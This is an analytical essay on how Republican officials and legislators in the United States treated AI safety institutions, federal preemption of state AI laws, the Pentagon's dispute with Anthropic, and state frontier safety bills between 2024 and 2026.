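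The equity amendment also provides a rough test of the narrow push claim. If the institute's connection with bias rules was what bothered Cruz, winning that amendment should have softened his opposition, but it does not seem to have done so. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that lawmakers hoped to attach the AISI bill to that year's defence policy bill but failed amid pushback from Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans. Cruz had lost on repeal and on foreign agreements and may have held out for those, but the result suggests that his other objections were enough to keep him opposed. Young and Blackburn also kept their position, and joined two Democrats in introducing the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) that February.

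### From AISI to CAISI

In January 2025, Trump revoked the order that had created AISI. The institute remained, but in February its staff feared layoffs. According to Fortune (2025), gutting it would be consistent with Trump's antipathy to Biden's policies but not with the stated position of Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary. Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing.

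Days after Vance's speech in Paris, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation. The government may have been following the political mood in Washington, but its decision shows that a government can drop content policy from a safety institute and keep the rest of its work.

The first reported change to AISI's work came in March 2025, in instructions to its outside scientific collaborators. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) relays a press report that NIST had told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of them. By April, Trump's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach both government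 scientists and their partners, according to *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025).

Of everything the administration did to the institute, this edit best fits the wholesale reading. Someone who objected only to content policy would have removed "AI fairness" and perhaps "responsible AI". Removing "AI safety" as well makes sense only if the editor thought it meant much the same thing, or disliked it for some other reason, such as its association with Biden. But the phrases described skills expected of partners in a research partnership, and deleting them from the paperwork, which is known here only second-hand, did not stop any testing. The instruction on ideological bias also gave the institute's partners a new task in content policy.

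Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had for too long served as a "guise" for "censorship and regulations". He added that innovators would no longer be limited by these standards.

Taken literally, a cabinet member is endorsing the wholesale reading here, since he treats the security rationale as a pretext. But Lutnick gave no example, and it is hard to think of one, because AISI had no power to limit anyone. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, were for collaboration on research and testing.

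The rest of Lutnick's announcement does not fit the accusation. He removed the word "safety" from the institute's name but made security testing its main business, which he would not have done if he believed that such testing was a disguise for censorship. CAISI would keep making voluntary agreements with developers and would lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also gave it work on foreign AI systems, including a search for *backdoors* (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system), and asked it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

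The word "demonstrable" may have mattered more. It resembles Cruz's complaint about theoretical dangers, and it could exclude one of the three kinds of catastrophe in California's law, a model that escapes its developer's control. Lutnick's list does not mention that risk, though the words "such as" leave room for it. If CAISI did less work on loss of control as a result, the reason was probably scepticism about the risk rather than complaints about "woke AI", since nobody thinks that testing for loss of control suppresses conservative speech.

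Even bias remained on the agenda in some form. When NIST renamed the institute's consortium of outside organisations in 2026, it planned six task groups, including, according to FedScoop, one on chemical and biological security and another on the "bias and limitations" of generative tools. The second group could be looking for prejudice against minorities, conservatives, or both.

### Testing and turnover in 2026

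CAISI expanded the testing agreements that House Republican staff had listed as a sign of government pressure. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, adding to those with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CIO Dive. The government could now examine five companies' models before release. If early access gives officials influence over what a model says, the Trump administration had more of that influence than Biden's did.

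The administration was less steady in how it treated the institute's leaders. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director, and replaced him almost at once. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says the White House had him removed when it realised he had worked there.

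The department gave a different account, which Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* for the conservative Daily Signal. In that account, Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked someone else. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The new director was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term.

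The department's account covers how far the appointment had gone but gives no reason for ending it, so it does not really contradict the Post's. Anthropic was by then in open conflict with the administration, which makes the Post's explanation plausible, but that explanation concerns hostility to a company. None of these accounts mentions anyone objecting to Burns's views on speech or to the tests he would have run. Cruz's old suspicion of AI companies that send their former employees into government would also have counted against Burns. Fall's appointment changed who led the testing, but the Commerce Department still described the job as evaluating frontier models.

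The next dispute was over secrecy. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Reports emerged later that month that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

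Republican Senator Ted Budd protested in a letter to the White House, asking it to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and to publish as much of that work as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He called CAISI's staff a trusted resource for leading AI companies and praised them for exposing security flaws in Chinese models. He did not mention censorship.

The turn to secrecy makes it harder to attribute CAISI's troubles to the censorship complaint. Cruz's staff had wanted officials to be more open about what they ask of technology companies, and a classified process that CISA helps run is less open.

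Fall resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The administration gave no reason, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the White House had just left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) later described a "tiny" division with no permanent leader and no published research, whose staff answered to the White House.

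CAISI was still testing models, and NIST still posted some of the results in July. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, cited one of them in a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). CAISI and its British counterpart had examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan required it to study them.

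In 2025 the administration spoke of censorship but kept the institute's security tests. In 2026 it weakened the institute's leadership and restricted its publications, and by then the administration's stated concern was national security.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon with safeguards that ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In early 2026 it refused to remove those safeguards. According to *From oversight to coercion*, a Miami Herald essay by the philosopher Michael Gregory, Trump then ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, the administration declared the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI had made a deal to take its place. Mitchell describes the refusal from the Pentagon's side, saying Anthropic declined a request for "unrestricted use" of its technology.

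The government never broke with Anthropic completely. Gregory writes that a week after the official ban, the military was still using Claude to choose bombing targets in Iran. Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, report that in April the chief of staff planned to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Mythos, a new model with dangerous hacking abilities. Mitchell, citing Axios, adds that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to only about 40 organisations.

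Gregory thinks the administration did real damage by attaching the word "woke" to basic ethics protections in its July 2025 order. The order did not change what companies were allowed to do, but it made those protections politically harder to keep. Once people see a safeguard as ideology, officials can present its removal as a correction without admitting that anyone is less safe. He also reports that Anthropic dropped the binding principles in its main safety policy during the clash. If he is right, a complaint about chatbots' politics had discredited limits on weapons and surveillance, and the wholesale reading had prevailed in practice.

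The mechanism is possible, but the order is weak evidence for it, because a ban on autonomous weapons has nothing to do with accuracy or partisan slant in a model's answers. To connect them, Gregory would need to show that officials rejected Anthropic's limits because they took them for left-wing politics. Officials may also call a company woke simply because it defied them, in which case the label doesn't explain the quarrel.

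Gregory's own account of the incentives makes the "woke" label even less important. He compares the companies' position to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by giving way, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held firm. If Anthropic keeps its safeguards and a rival drops them, the rival gets a contract that may be worth billions of dollars. If both keep them, the protections might survive, but neither can trust the other to do so. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the pressure it describes comes from the contract, so it would apply to any powerful buyer that wanted the safeguards gone, whatever the reason.

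A simpler explanation is that the Pentagon would not let a supplier decide what the military may do. On this view, the administration accepted safety limits as long as it set them. Its conduct in June supports this. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their offensive cyber capabilities and lifted them about two weeks later, according to Mitchell in *SCOOP*. NDTV reports that the controls lasted nearly three weeks and that Lutnick ended them because the company had addressed the government's safety concerns. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

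Within a few months, the same administration had punished a company for keeping safeguards and restricted its models until officials were satisfied with the safeguards on them. A general belief that safety limits are woke cannot explain both actions. The administration opposed limits on the government but wanted limits on hackers and foreign users. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how involved CAISI and Lutnick had become by then, with Lutnick discussing wider access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit while Fall held technical meetings in Washington.

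The control explanation also has a gap, because it depends on what OpenAI agreed to. If OpenAI's contract contained much the same limits, the Pentagon was evidently willing to accept them, and hostility to Anthropic in particular becomes more likely. The "woke" complaint might well be part of that hostility. If OpenAI accepted unrestricted use, the dispute was about control. Gregory describes how quickly the deal was made and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to his board that it looked "opportunistic and sloppy", but does not give its terms.

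Anthropic was defending limits that it had placed on a customer, whereas frontier safety rules are duties that the government places on AI companies. A Republican who thinks no company should tell the army how to fight can also believe, for the same reason, that elected officials should tell AI companies how to test their models.

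## The 2025 attempts to block state AI laws

Republicans fought over who may set rules for AI companies before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House tried to stop the states from setting such rules. Some of the conservatives who complained loudest about technology companies helped defeat the plan, even though people who saw AI rules as a means of censorship had a reason to support it: it would have restricted Democratic legislatures in California and New York.

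### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

Adam Thierer of R Street first proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. In May 2025 the House included one in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. California House Democrats (2025) described it as a ten-year moratorium on state and local enforcement of AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the package, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had, according to The Dispatch.

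The Senate took up the package under *reconciliation*, which lets a simple majority pass budget legislation. The Byrd Rule bars from such bills any provision that is mainly about something other than the budget, so a ban on state regulation was clearly at risk of being removed. Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States would have had to observe a "temporary pause" to stay eligible for additional funds from BEAD, the federal broadband programme, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version, but it let opponents argue that states could lose more than the $500 million the bill provided for AI deployment. Axios reported warnings that a state that regulated AI would put its share of the full $42 billion programme at risk.

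Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a large music industry, was the loudest Republican opponent. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause, with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Activists on the left and right attacked the deal. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) describes a letter in which 140 mostly left-leaning groups argued that the deal's vague standards would let companies challenge nearly any state law in court. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the WarRoom podcast, said he had called Blackburn. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, urged Bannon's audience to phone their senators. Davis told AP he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral.

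Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and fellow Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the lone vote against striking the moratorium. Some accounts wrongly name Cruz, who voted to remove his own provision. One person with knowledge of the matter told Time that Tillis, voting after 4 a.m., may have made a mistake. He later defended the moratorium to The Dispatch, however, arguing that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow America down while China sped up.

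### The reasons Republican opponents gave

The censorship complaint appears in some of the opponents' statements but is the main argument in only one of them.

| Opponent | Main reason in the reported statement | Censorship complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Republican governors | States' power to protect their citizens | Absent |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | States' rights, and uncertainty about what AI will be able to do | Absent |
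| Josh Hawley | Job losses | Absent |
| Steve Bannon | States' rights | Absent |
| Mike Davis | An "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" | Absent |
| Marsha Blackburn | Protection of children and artists | Conservatives named as a third group at risk |
| Media Research Center | State laws against censorship | The main argument |

The most formal of these statements was a letter of 27 June from 17 Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, which asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the provision. As examples of state laws, the governors cited Arkansas laws on AI and copyright, the use of people's likenesses and sexually explicit fakes, and a Utah law that makes companies disclose when someone is dealing with an AI. They endorsed Trump's aim of American dominance in AI but would not give up the states' powers to achieve it. The letter does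 not mention censorship or catastrophic risk.

The governors wrote that people would be at risk until "basic rules ensuring safety and fairness" took effect, a phrase that bears on the wholesale reading. Both words had fallen out of favour in Washington that spring, when NIST cut "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside scientists. The seventeen Republican governors evidently still thought they could use them in a letter to their own party's leaders. But they meant consumer protection, so the letter is not evidence that they wanted duties on frontier developers.

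The list of signatories is weak evidence against the reverse claim. Texas and Florida had passed laws to stop social media companies from removing conservative speech, and a moratorium might have endangered those laws. If fear of corporate censorship had driven the governors who signed, the governors of those two states would have been the most likely to sign, but neither did. The evidence is weak because governors have many reasons not to sign a letter.

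Greene and Hawley came closer to the concerns behind frontier safety rules. Greene wrote that nobody could know what AI would be able to do a decade from now, and called it potentially dangerous to tie the states' hands. Her argument about future capabilities would apply to models that help with weapons as well as to those that make fake pictures. Hawley, who has elsewhere spoken about losing control of AI, asked The Dispatch whether America would have any accountants, lawyers or truck drivers left.

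Republican state legislators mostly defended their own authority. Doug Fiefia of Utah, who had worked at Google for five years, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, told AP that she wanted a limited federal law with clear guardrails on national security and interstate commerce that left other matters to the states. Her proposal could include testing models for weapons risks, depending on what the guardrails were.

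### When the suspected censor is a company

Blackburn supplied the best-known evidence for the reverse claim, that these complaints strengthened Republican support for regulating AI. She told Wired that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". A week after the vote, she repeated the idea in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025), which presented state governments as preventing large technology companies from exploiting all three groups. A conservative who accepts this argument has a reason to want more regulation of AI companies because of how they treat conservatives.

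The rest of her article is about the other two groups, creators and children. She cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, and an Arkansas law against explicit AI images of children. She also mentions a North Dakota ban on stalking people with AI-powered robots and drones. She doesn't cite any law that protects conservatives or any case of an AI company mistreating one. The federal measures she wanted first cover children's online safety, digital copies of performers, and privacy.

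The censorship complaint helped her sell her position to other conservatives, but her conduct during the negotiations suggests that it did not determine that position. Her deal with Cruz had exceptions for laws protecting children and creators, but the reported terms had none for laws protecting conservatives from censorship. She withdrew after advocates said that what Axios called a loophole would remove Tennessee's protections for children and artists. She had also been sponsoring the bill to make AISI permanent since 2024, so the complaint did not lead her to start supporting federal AI safety work during this fight.

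The best source for an argument that rests on censorship alone is NewsBusters' *AI Race Continues* (2025), an article on the Media Research Center's website. It objects that a ten-year moratorium would have prevented states from protecting free speech as Texas and Florida had tried to do, leaving technology companies to censor "with near impunity". It calls the five-year compromise "far worse" because it would have been a "one-way ratchet" that took nearly all the force from state laws against censorship by AI companies but preserved state rules that encourage censorship, such as those of New York Democrats.

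NewsBusters claimed that the Supreme Court had recently upheld the anti-censorship statutes, but in 2024 the court sent the Texas and Florida cases back to lower courts without upholding either law. The laws also targeted social media platforms, so a moratorium on AI rules would have applied to them only if judges counted automated moderation as AI. The reasoning is still coherent, because a federal ban on state AI laws blocks conservative legislatures as well as liberal ones, and a conservative who mainly fears Google would be giving up one of the few tools available against it.

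NewsBusters welcomes the amendment's defeat but adds that senators seemed to have acted for reasons other than free speech. This admission carries more weight because the writer had a strong incentive to conclude the opposite.

There is better evidence that a broader distrust of technology companies mattered. AP reported that conservatives who believed these companies had stifled speech during the pandemic and around elections did not want to give them a free pass on AI. Thierer, whose idea had just been defeated, said that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" had been "the differentiating factor". He knew both camps and had no wish to credit his opponents, although blaming animus is also a way to avoid conceding that they had a point. Neither account separates anger about censorship from anger about monopoly, children or jobs. The grievance AP describes also began with social media companies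 in 2020, before anyone was complaining about ChatGPT.

Complaints about "woke AI" also did not predict which side a conservative would take on the moratorium. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, worked for a start-up called Uncensored AI, so he presumably took AI censorship seriously. He supported the moratorium, arguing that it would stop "blue states like California and New York" from handing the future to China.

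Fournier and NewsBusters can both dislike AI censorship and still disagree about the moratorium because the censor could be a company or a government. The First Amendment restrains governments but lets private firms decide what their products say, so a customer who objects to a slanted chatbot can only switch to another one or ask a legislature for a law. To someone who blames companies, a ban on state laws therefore removes the main check on the censor. But if the censor is a government that uses its power over companies to change what their models say, as House Judiciary staff had feared federal regulators would, a ban on state laws protects speech by taking that power away from the states.

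The Media Research Center has used both arguments without contradicting itself, since it wanted AISI closed out of suspicion of the government and opposed the moratorium out of suspicion of companies. In the same article, NewsBusters warns against using "safety" as a "cudgel" that leaves openings for censorship. Its example is the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which it attributes to Democrats. Blackburn, who also opposed the moratorium, calls the act her own bipartisan bill and wanted Congress to pass it.

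Distrust of AI companies is a less clear reason to support frontier safety rules than to oppose the moratorium. The complaint about political bias leads directly to laws about content, such as a ban on political discrimination by chatbots. Requiring companies to publish plans for preventing their models from helping with biological weapons would do nothing about slanted answers. To support such a requirement because of the complaint, people would have to generalise from "these companies lie to us about politics" to "these companies can't be trusted with anything dangerous". Some people probably do reason like that, and AP's phrase about a free pass on something so risky comes close to it. The arguments against the moratorium are therefore fairly good evidence that the complaint strengthened support for letting states regulate AI companies, but weak evidence that it strengthened support for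 frontier safety rules.

### What the vote can prove

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, said the vote showed "massive bipartisan opposition to letting AI companies run amok". That opposition was weaker than the vote count suggests, at least among Republicans.

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus wanted the moratorium out, the amendment needed only four Republicans to reach 51. Press accounts identify four who resisted the provision or sponsored its removal: Blackburn, Hawley, Collins and Rand Paul of Kentucky. There may well have been others. Once the deal had collapsed and the moratorium lacked the votes, as Perrigo and Chow report, its remaining supporters dropped it. They had nothing to gain by defending a lost provision that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had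 opposed.

The other 48 Republicans, including Cruz, also voted to strike the moratorium, but their votes are little evidence of what they believed, because a senator could vote to strike this moratorium and still want a better one. Cruz told reporters within weeks that the moratorium would "absolutely" come back. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for *preemption*, meaning federal law that displaces state law on the same subject. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, one of AISI's Republican sponsors, said everybody would win with a single national policy agreed in advance.

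The senators were also voting on state power over almost every kind of AI law. After the vote, Cantwell cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as examples. California did not enact SB 53 until September, so no senator had to decide whether to keep a frontier safety law already in force. A Republican could therefore vote to protect Tennessee's singers without taking a position on whether OpenAI should report its safety tests.

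Cruz and Blackburn had both complained about woke AI, yet they led opposite camps, which suggests that the complaint did not push Republicans in one direction. In AP's and The Dispatch's reporting, the moratorium's supporters mostly cited China and the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules. Stopping liberal states from making AI woke was not their main argument in July, but five months later the White House made it one of its formal reasons for acting against state laws.

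### The defence bill and the December order

That autumn the White House tried again through the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Republicans split much as before. *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules* (Justin) names Sanders, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida among the critics. Semafor reported in December that House Republicans had failed to attach the ban to the bill. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, wanted a national standard that states could exceed, and she too gave Tennessee's protections for singers as an example.

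On the other side, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI attacked a "patchwork of conflicting, ideologically driven rules". His group is affiliated with Leading the Future, the industry-funded political committee that opposed a New York safety bill. Only the words "ideologically driven" echo the complaint about "woke AI"; the rest of his argument is about compliance costs, start-ups and China. That is roughly what we would expect if the complaint were cover for other aims. But the evidence is two words from a single statement, and Leamer may have meant them sincerely.

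Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He objected that state AI laws create 50 different regimes, increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models", and sometimes regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

The only law Trump named in the order is Colorado's, which was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". He wrote that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. This is a serious argument, and "may" is the right word because the effect depends on the model. Adjusting a lender's model to narrow a racial gap in its scores may make its predictions of default worse if they were accurate, or better if the gap came from flawed data. The order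 does not mention SB 53, New York's frontier safety law (the RAISE Act), or catastrophic risk.

Trump's instructions to federal agencies could still affect frontier safety laws. He told the Commerce Secretary to list "onerous" state laws, including at least two kinds. The first is laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs", which matches the complaint about Colorado's law. The second is laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Disclosure is the core of California's SB 53. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An FCC standard weaker than California's could displace part of SB 53 even if nobody mentioned politics or bias.

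The objection to compelled disclosure is that the state is violating an AI company's speech rights, whereas Blackburn's version of the censorship complaint is that the company is violating other people's rights. A conservative who believes that Google hides its political bias should, if anything, want it to disclose more.

The complaint is a stated reason for the order, but the order would also work without it. If every reference to ideology and truthful outputs were removed, Trump would still have a policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation, a Justice Department task force to sue states, a threat to their broadband money, the FCC proceeding and a plan for legislation. He would lose one of his three objections, one category of state law that the Commerce Secretary must list, and an instruction to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. This is some of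 the better evidence for the claim that the complaint was cover, since Republican leaders had pursued the same goal in the summer on grounds of cost and competition with China. It isn't conclusive, because the White House had issued its order against "woke AI" in between and may have come to care more about the subject.

The order exempts state laws on child safety, AI computing and data centre infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI, and it leaves room to add other topics. These exemptions apply only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to recommend to Congress, and do not limit the task force's lawsuits or the withholding of funds. The list does not include frontier safety laws or state laws against censorship by AI companies, although Trump said that the national framework should prevent censorship. The Media Research Center's objection to the moratorium would apply to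 the order too.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Justice Department created the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. In a memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, Attorney General Pam Bondi stressed freeing companies from "cumbersome regulation" and planned to challenge laws that interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal rules.

The department's first intervention against a state AI law focused instead on discrimination. On 9 April Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's law, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. Its argument rests on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. Colorado's law required companies to prevent unintended disparate impacts but exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.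 The department argued that developers would have to discriminate to comply. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs its civil rights division, said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" are illegal. Brett Shumate, who runs the civil division, complained about false results and barriers to innovation.

The case closely fits the narrow reading. The department objected to bias rules for services such as mortgage lending, university admissions and hiring. Its equal protection argument does not apply to a law like California's SB 53, which does not require developers to consider anyone's race. SB 53 had by then been in force since 1 January (EDUCAUSE, *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*, 2026).

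Colorado soon retreated from its AI law. By July, Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described the state's rules as already repealed, while the law firm Arnold & Porter called the act "since-revised" in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC (2026) still used Colorado as its example that month when it proposed the policy statement Trump had requested. Under the proposal, a company that distorts its system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological goals could be deceiving consumers, and federal law would override state law where the two conflict.

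According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), safety measures such as blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks would raise no issue under the FTC's proposed policy. The commission could have classified refusals as distorted output but chose not to. Officials who saw AI safety as disguised censorship would probably not have separated safety measures from distorted output in this way.

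The complaint also led to the FTC's proposal to regulate AI companies. This fits the reverse claim, except that the proposal would regulate content. EFF (2026), the digital rights group, objected that the proposal would let the commission decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vagueness would invite *jawboning*, or informal official pressure on private speakers. Cruz's staff had made much the same objection to the Biden administration's dealings with technology companies.

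Guidance on which states would lose access to broadband money was due on 11 March, but the agency responsible postponed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that the guidance was still not out on 30 September, with about $21 billion left in the programme. Two Republicans, Collins and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, signed a letter asking for it, but they wanted to know how states could spend the money and were not defending AI laws. The delay may still put some pressure on legislatures, since none of them can tell how much funding a new AI law would cost their state.

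The Commerce Department had also not published its list of onerous laws when the law firm Jenner & Block discussed the Colorado case in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). That matters for frontier safety rules because the clock on the FCC's deadline for considering a national disclosure standard starts when the list is published. In November the Justice Department created another task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

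Some Republicans did want the administration to act against a frontier safety law. S&P Global reports that a letter from Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy added the RAISE Act to the likely targets. They argued that the act applies so broadly that it makes New York a "de facto national regulator". This is an objection to one state governing the others, and a Republican could make the same objection to a state law on car emissions. The White House also pressed Republicans in Utah over their own frontier safety bill, without waiting for the courts or for Congress's new preemption bills.

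## How Republican state legislators voted on frontier safety bills

By July 2026 Congress had not passed a frontier safety law, but California and New York had, and Illinois was close to doing so. The votes in those states are the best record of how elected Republicans treat such a law. The bills also come close to a test that would help show whether complaints about "woke AI" weakened Republican support or something else did, because they deal with catastrophic risk and have very little to do with speech or bias.

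*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the think tank CSIS, compares frontier AI rules in America and abroad. Every American bill it examined covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control over the system. The European Union's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The American bills leave out these two categories, which are the ones that would worry a conservative who fears censorship.

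### The roll calls

The table covers the three frontier bills that passed in Democratic states and three that Republicans introduced in states their party controls. It leaves out bills on chatbots, bills on discrimination and bills that deal only with child safety.

| Bill | Main duty | Sponsor's party | Republican votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Democratic | Senate, May, on a narrower bill: 10 for, 0 against. Assembly, September: 4 for, 7 against, 9 not voting | Signed September 2025 |
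| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Write a safety plan before release; report incidents within 72 hours | Democratic | Senate: at least 17 for, at most 1 against. Assembly: passed, no party split published with the bill's history | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Adopt safety protocols; hire an outside auditor every year | Democratic | "Nearly unanimous support" from both parties together | Passed; on the governor's desk in June 2026 |
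| Utah, Fiefia's bill (2026) | Publish safety and child-protection plans | Republican | No floor vote | Failed when the session ended in March 2026 |
| Nebraska Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act (2026) | Submit and publish safety plans; run a formal system for reducing risk | Republican | None reported | Not law by July 2026 |
| Tennessee safety-plan bill (2026) | Publish detailed safety plans | Republican | None reported | Not law by July 2026 |

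California has the most detailed record. The California *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) names everyone who voted on SB 53 on 12 September, when the bill passed 59 to 7. The Journal does not list members' parties, but the chamber's 20 Republicans voted together on procedural motions that day. The table shows the party split found by matching the names in those votes to the names in the SB 53 vote.

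Four of those 20 Republicans (20%) voted for the bill. Leaving out the nine who did not vote raises the share to 4 of 11, or 36%, but the lower figure is fairer. A bill like this one needs 41 of the Assembly's 80 votes however many members take part, so not voting has the same effect as voting no and attracts less attention. The nine were also present, since all of them voted for a gambling bill that the Assembly took up immediately before SB 53. Among Democrats, 55 of 60 (92%) voted for SB 53.

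Republican senators had treated the bill quite differently in the spring, when all of them voted for it. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the 37 senators who voted in favour on 28 May. Nobody voted against it, and the three senators with no recorded vote were Democrats. But the bill was smaller then. It protected employees who report dangers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. As late as July, its title was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", according to FastDemocracy's *CalCompute* (2025).

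In July a California Assembly committee added much heavier duties, including yearly outside audits from 2030, which legislators later removed. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the first votes against the bill in any committee or chamber on 29 August. In September the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8. LegiScan gives only totals for that vote, but the Senate had ten Republicans, so several of them had probably changed sides.

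The change in the bill is a simpler explanation for the shift from a unanimous vote to divided ones than complaints about "woke AI". In May, Republican senators were voting on protections for whistleblowers. In September, they were voting on whether to make companies publish safety plans and report incidents to the state, with fines if they failed. Trump signed his order against "woke AI" on 23 July, between the unanimous vote and the divided ones, so the timing is consistent with the complaints having weakened support. But on the same day, in the AI Action Plan, he also opposed state AI rules on grounds of cost.

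The wording of SB 53 counts against complaints about "woke AI" as the cause of Republican opposition. The official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), describes CalCompute as a cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". "Equitable" is the word most likely to irritate a critic of woke AI, since Cruz had attacked equitable design by name in his US Senate amendment. Yet CalCompute was the part of the bill that Republican senators had already voted for, and the opposition appeared after lawmakers added provisions on catastrophic risk.

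New York's Republicans were more supportive, and the bill they voted on had included safety duties from the start. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 on 12 June 2025, according to PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. Democrats held 41 of the 63 seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republicans (77%) voted for it. Two Republicans, Anthony Palumbo and George Borrello, also cosponsored the bill.

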